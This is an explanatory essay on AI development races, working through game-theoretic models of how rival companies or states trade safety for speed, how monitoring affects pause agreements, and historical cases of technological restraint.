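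### How much time the delay gained

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The author still believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff might also be able to confirm the delay from inside. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start.

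In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

A six-week delay at one company can postpone the danger by only a few days, because the danger begins when the first company builds a dangerous system. Suppose Anthropic would have built one on 1 June and a rival on 4 June. If Anthropic is six weeks late, the rival's system comes first, and the danger begins three days later than it would have. If the rival would have been first anyway, Anthropic's delay doesn't postpone the danger at all. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it could start in January with better methods than it had in November and make up some of the lost time.

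Such an estimate depends on guesses about who is ahead and how much AI is speeding up research. It also measures only time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or better aligned, the delay could reduce the danger even if it didn't postpone it.

The 14-day wait slows Anthropic only slightly, for a different reason. It applies only to research that would make future models more capable, and researchers can still use older models for that work. If a new model would make them 20% faster, they lose just under three days of work at the old pace by going without it for 14 days. On the same assumption, they would lose 12 to 18 days for each new model under the legal wait Amodei proposed, and no American rival could use the time to overtake.

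## What race models and surveys of past restraint predict

Amodei's plan of September 2026 assumes that AI companies will slow down if their rivals do, and that outside evaluators can help them trust one another. Economists and philosophers have studied such assumptions with mathematical models of races, which let them vary one condition at a time. Other researchers have searched history for technologies that people could have built but did not. The models differ on whether greater danger makes builders more careful, and many of the historical examples have more ordinary explanations than restraint.

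### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which each team decides only how careful to be.

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
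4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The American Joint Chiefs, who called a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb "intolerable" in 1949, had an enmity close to 1, while the scientific advisers who thought the country could accept coming second had a lower one.

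Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team might know its budget and staff but not how hard AI will be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, we can look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning here a level of safety that each team would keep if the others chose it too. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, changes two things.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. If it wins, it can expect to get s, and if a rival wins, it can expect s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.
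- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. The expected loss is ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). At any higher level of safety, a team would gain by taking fewer precautions. When safety is lower, overtaking a rival is worth less because everyone's AI is likely to fail, so a team would gain by taking more care. If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

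With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 1/2, while five teams each choose 1/5, which raises the chance to 4/5. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero with two teams and to 3/5 with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favouring technical methods that offer little reward for skimping on safety. In this version of the model, a new AI company makes a race more dangerous even if it is as careful as its competitors, because every team then takes fewer precautions.

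### Why knowledge can make a race more dangerous

In this model, teams take more risks when they know more about the race. The results below are for two teams, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | The winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 1 | 0 |
| Their own capability | Half its capability | 1/3 |
| Both teams' capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 5/12 |

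Without information, μ/(en) is 1, so both teams are completely safe. A team that cut corners might be adding risk to a race it would have won anyway.

A team that knows it is weak has less reason to worry about the extra danger from cutting corners on safety, because that danger matters only if it wins, and it will probably lose unless it cuts corners. The stronger team cannot tell how close its rival is, so it gives up some safety too. In this example, each team does best by choosing a safety level equal to half its capability, and the more capable team wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so average safety is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

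When both teams' capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2. If the leader chose a safety of 0.7, the other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. It would then have almost a 30% chance of success, whereas it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.4, at which point the other team could not win even without any precautions. This leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety of 0.8, with a 20% chance of disaster.

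Ignorance is always at least as safe as either kind of knowledge, but private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge. With μ and e both at 1/2, the chance of disaster is 1/2 when the teams know nothing, 7/9 when each knows only its own capability and 2/3 when everything is public. More teams can also reduce the chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With e = 1/2 and μ = 6, the chance is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

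### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

In the 2013 model, teams take more precautions when a disaster would be worse for them. Enmity, written e, is a team's loss from coming second divided by its loss from a disaster. If a team would lose 10 units by coming second and 20 in a disaster, e is 1/2. If it would lose 40 in a disaster, e is only 1/4, and the team takes more precautions.

Tan (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan considers two states that are ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Suppose deploying it costs 10 and has an 80% chance of working. If it works, the first state to deploy gains 50 and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both suffer the same disaster.

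| | Expected result if the disaster costs each state 500 | If it costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 40 − 100 − 10 = −70 | 40 − 200 − 10 = −170 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −100 | −200 |

Deploying first is better by 30 in both columns. The expected loss from the disaster, however large, appears in both rows, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which states would deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In this example, the range runs from 12.5 to 137.5 when the disaster causes a loss of 500, and its upper end rises to 262.5 when the loss is 1,000.

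This gets worse when states are confident in their own caution. If each state thinks its rival's AI has only a 70% chance of working, deploying first is better by 80 when a disaster means a loss of 500, and by 130 when it means a loss of 1,000. Such a state therefore has more reason to deploy first the more it fears a disaster. Several founders of AI companies reasoned similarly.

The comparison leaves out an outcome both states would prefer, in which neither deploys and both get 0. Tan omits it because the model describes a race already under way, in which one state will deploy if the other waits. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to strike first. The result therefore depends on what a state expects its rival to do.

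Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. The loser could receive a share of the prize. In the example with a disaster costing 500, that share would have to be about 48%. Or each state could put up a deposit before deploying its AI and lose the deposit if an independent body had not certified the AI as safe. The deposit would have to be 1,000, twice what the disaster would cost one state. Tan accepts that nobody could afford this if the disaster were global, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

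### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Both earn profits throughout the race. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than AI can advance at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research does.

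Suppose that a year of full-speed AI work raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety advances half as fast as AI does at full speed. If the risk doesn't depend on how far AI is ahead of safety, the model's formulas give these results.

| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
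| Above 10% | Only pacing |

Firms that race make half a year more progress each year than firms that pace themselves. A firm's own extra progress raises its profits by about 10% and its rival's lowers them by about 5%, so when both race, each gains about 5% a year. If the risk is below 5%, even a perfectly reliable agreement to slow down would not be worth it to them. If the risk is above 10%, a firm in the lead does better by slowing down for a while, even if it expects its rival to keep racing, because AI does not get ahead of safety until the rival catches up. Between 5% and 10%, both firms would prefer that they both pace themselves, but neither can achieve this alone.

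Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the limits would fall to 2.5% and 5%. But firms already far ahead of safety may keep racing regardless of the limits, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much profit. Pacing is therefore easier to start early.

Tan and Fudenberg and Koh disagree because they start from different assumptions.

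| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | The winner takes almost everything | Both firms keep earning, and the leader earns more |
| Decision | Deployment is irreversible and ends the race | Firms can slow down, stop and start again |
| Rival | Deploys if this state waits | Can see a slowdown and match it |
| Effect of greater danger | None, or more haste | More pacing |

A winner-takes-all prize does not by itself explain Tan's result. Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In one version, the winner takes everything and racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. If the states are equally capable, their formulas imply that a joint pause can last once both consider a disaster at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they consider it more than 8.9 times as bad, each should pause even if the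 other races. When the loser keeps half the value of winning, these figures fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. Sharing the prize therefore makes a pause easier, but isn't required for one, because pausing in this model can lower the chance of disaster, whereas in Tan's model a state that waits only lets its rival decide.

The AI industry in 2026 is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh describe. Several companies sell competing models, and they have repeatedly overtaken one another within months. That could change if one company's AI began improving itself too quickly for anyone else to respond. Tan's assumptions would then fit better, and the companies might not recognise the decisive step until one of them had taken it.

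All these models assume that a disaster would harm the builders too, and that the builders know this. They therefore give no reason to expect restraint from a company like Ethyl, whose leaded petrol mostly harmed other people.

### What rivals should be able to see

Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore considered the case where each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm could then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responded. With the same profit figures and a discount rate of 12% a year, a risk of 5.5% a year can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than about a year and a half. If the risk is 7% a year, the delay can be up to about six and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could make pacing easier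 to sustain.

This result is compatible with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest, because the two models concern different uses of information. The teams in the 2013 model make a single choice and cannot react to one another. They can learn only who is likely to win, which encourages the weaker team to gamble. The firms in the 2026 model can react, so information lets them catch a rival that has stopped pacing itself, and the expectation of being caught discourages cheating.

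Both effects could occur in a real race. An inspector who reported only whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit would expose cheating without telling rivals how good the company's models were. Publishing detailed test results would reveal both. The two kinds of information may be hard to separate, because evidence that a company is going too fast usually reveals something about how far it has got.

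Better monitoring can also do harm before it helps. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) assumes that a firm that stops developing AI can never restart, though it keeps earning money from what it has already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster can be stable, because neither firm expects its own decision to stop to influence the other in time.

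Their results also depend on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational and not a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster however good the monitoring is. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring may tempt each firm to keep going until it has seen the other stop, which can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped early. Even faster monitoring can restore that arrangement. Tan describes a related problem with inspections. They may reassure a state while its rival is far from finished, but if they show that the rival is about to deploy, the state may rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

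### How long an agreement could last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examined how much monitoring two countries would need if they agreed to pause. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of discoveries to use, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. A leading country therefore has more time to respond to cheating than its lead suggests.

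Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other side finds out in time to resume its own work. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating yields about 2.5 on average (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), so it is no better than keeping the agreement. This agrees with Katzke and Futerman's view that verification can be far from perfect. But a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it had misjudged the odds, would succeed about two times in three.

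The agreement becomes harder to protect over time. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader must therefore detect cheating sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower also commits to matching the leader's safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

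Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not a sound basis for planning. The mechanism is more useful because it applies to any pause in which countries stop training models but keep buying chips. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China. By Gan's reasoning, such an agreement would need monitoring that became cheaper or faster over time, or a limit on new computing power.

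### Technologies that people did not build

Historical surveys can test whether restraint happens outside the models. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He put the list at about 160 candidates and said many still needed much more investigation. He discussed some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

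The cases vary widely. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up work on radioactive dust weapons. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The Soviet Union cancelled an early national computer network. In England, investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

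Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider trying to prevent anyone from building it, as well as trying to build a safer one first. She also questioned the comparison between AI and a classic arms race in an article for TIME.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition than Maas. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three such cases. The estimates of what people gave up come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are very rough.

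| Technology | What people gave up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and governments banned plants or made them costly |
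| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | At least $1 trillion and 100,000 lives during the Covid pandemic | Ethics boards rarely allow them |

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concluded from these cases that strong social norms can outweigh large rewards, especially when regulators enforce them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers without permission might not have survived the scandal, however useful its results were. Korzekwa also argued that regulators have reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

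A small scientific field can block research by treating a subject as taboo, but one respected member can break the taboo. In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

The three cases are better evidence for rules and outside pressure than for voluntary restraint. Italy's voters and politicians stopped its nuclear plants, and ethics boards stopped the vaccine trials. Geoengineering comes closest to voluntary restraint, because scientists discouraged one another from studying it, but campaigners also stopped particular experiments. The restraint may also have been a mistake. Korzekwa thinks the public is badly wrong to support the present rules on nuclear safety, and faster vaccine trials might have saved many lives.

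### Which cases count as restraint

One objection to such lists is that people drop most technologies because they cost too much or do not work well. Maas acknowledges that this explains some of his cases. He attributes others to political infighting or instability, and only a few seem to him to reflect real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion.

Teller's giant bomb shows how easily a practical decision not to build a weapon can be mistaken for moral restraint. The bomb would have had a thousand times the energy of the first American hydrogen device but, by Lee DuBridge's 1949 estimate, would have destroyed only about a hundred times the area. A hundred smaller bombs could do the same damage and would be far easier to deliver, so military planners had reason not to build the giant one even if they had no moral objection to it.

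Electric cars are a similar case. They sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. Poor batteries are at least as likely an explanation, and would also have made electric cars worse for touring.

The objection does not apply to a case if the technology worked or very probably would have, the people who gave it up expected to gain from it, and concern about harm was a main reason they stopped.

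| Case | Did it work? | Would those who stopped have gained? | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gigaton bomb | Probably | Very little | No |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Not at a reasonable cost | Perhaps | Doubtful, since cost and risk both counted against it |
| Soviet computer network | Perhaps | Perhaps | No, since concern about harm does not appear to have been the reason |
| Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes | Yes, in other countries | Often | Some of them |
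| Geoengineering | Unknown | Unclear who would have | Partly |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Yes, in France | Yes, as a country | Yes, but through law |
| Deliberate infection in Covid vaccine trials | Very probably | The public would have, and the companies perhaps not | Yes for the public, through ethics rules |

The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes may be the most important cases, because the bomb worked and other governments wanted it badly. But states gave up their programmes for different reasons. South Korea, for example, stopped in the 1970s under American pressure, so its decision was not really voluntary. The biologists' pause of 1974 also counts as voluntary restraint, since the experiments worked and the scientists stopped because they were worried.

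Geoengineering is harder to classify because its opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe, while their opposition prevents the research that might show this. Korzekwa is mainly unsure whether anyone in the three investigated cases was really tempted to go ahead. A cooler planet would be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but no company could charge everyone for it. Pfizer might have earned little extra by finishing its vaccine a month earlier.

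### What a list of examples leaves out

Maas argues that lists of past restraint probably understate how often people hold back, because quietly dropped projects leave few records. Historians may also assume that an unbuilt technology could never have worked, when it might have.

Other biases make restraint look more common than it is. People who search for examples of restraint will find them, but a list of those examples does not show how many dangerous technologies people went ahead with. Suppose that 50 of Maas's 160 candidates prove to be real cases of restraint. If people had considered building 100 dangerous technologies in all, they would have held back on half of them, but if they had considered 5,000, they would have held back on only 1%. To estimate the true rate, researchers would need to list the dangerous technologies that people seriously considered at some date, whatever happened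 to them later, and then find out how many they built, which neither survey did.

Restraint can end after it has been listed as a success. Someone may build a technology in 2030 that nobody had built by 2026, but one that has already spread is hard to abolish.

### How AI compares

Maas thinks that AI lacks several features that helped people hold back in the past. Some abandoned technologies would have taken years of work to become useful, while AI companies can sell each improved model. One institution often controlled a whole line of research and could cancel it, whereas several companies and countries are developing AI. The race models also predict less restraint under these conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms tolerate more danger before slowing down when each advance brings larger profits, and in the simplest version of the 2013 model, teams take fewer precautions when there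 are more of them.

Public opposition is one reason for more hope. Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people viewed building AI in violation of regulations the way they now view building an illegal nuclear reactor. But such a norm needs a clear line between permitted and forbidden work, and a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. A ban in one country may also achieve less against AI than against nuclear power. Someone who worries about nuclear waste can reasonably think that two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a ban in one country reduces the harm even if its neighbours keep building. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a country that banned such systems would still be at risk from any country that allowed them.
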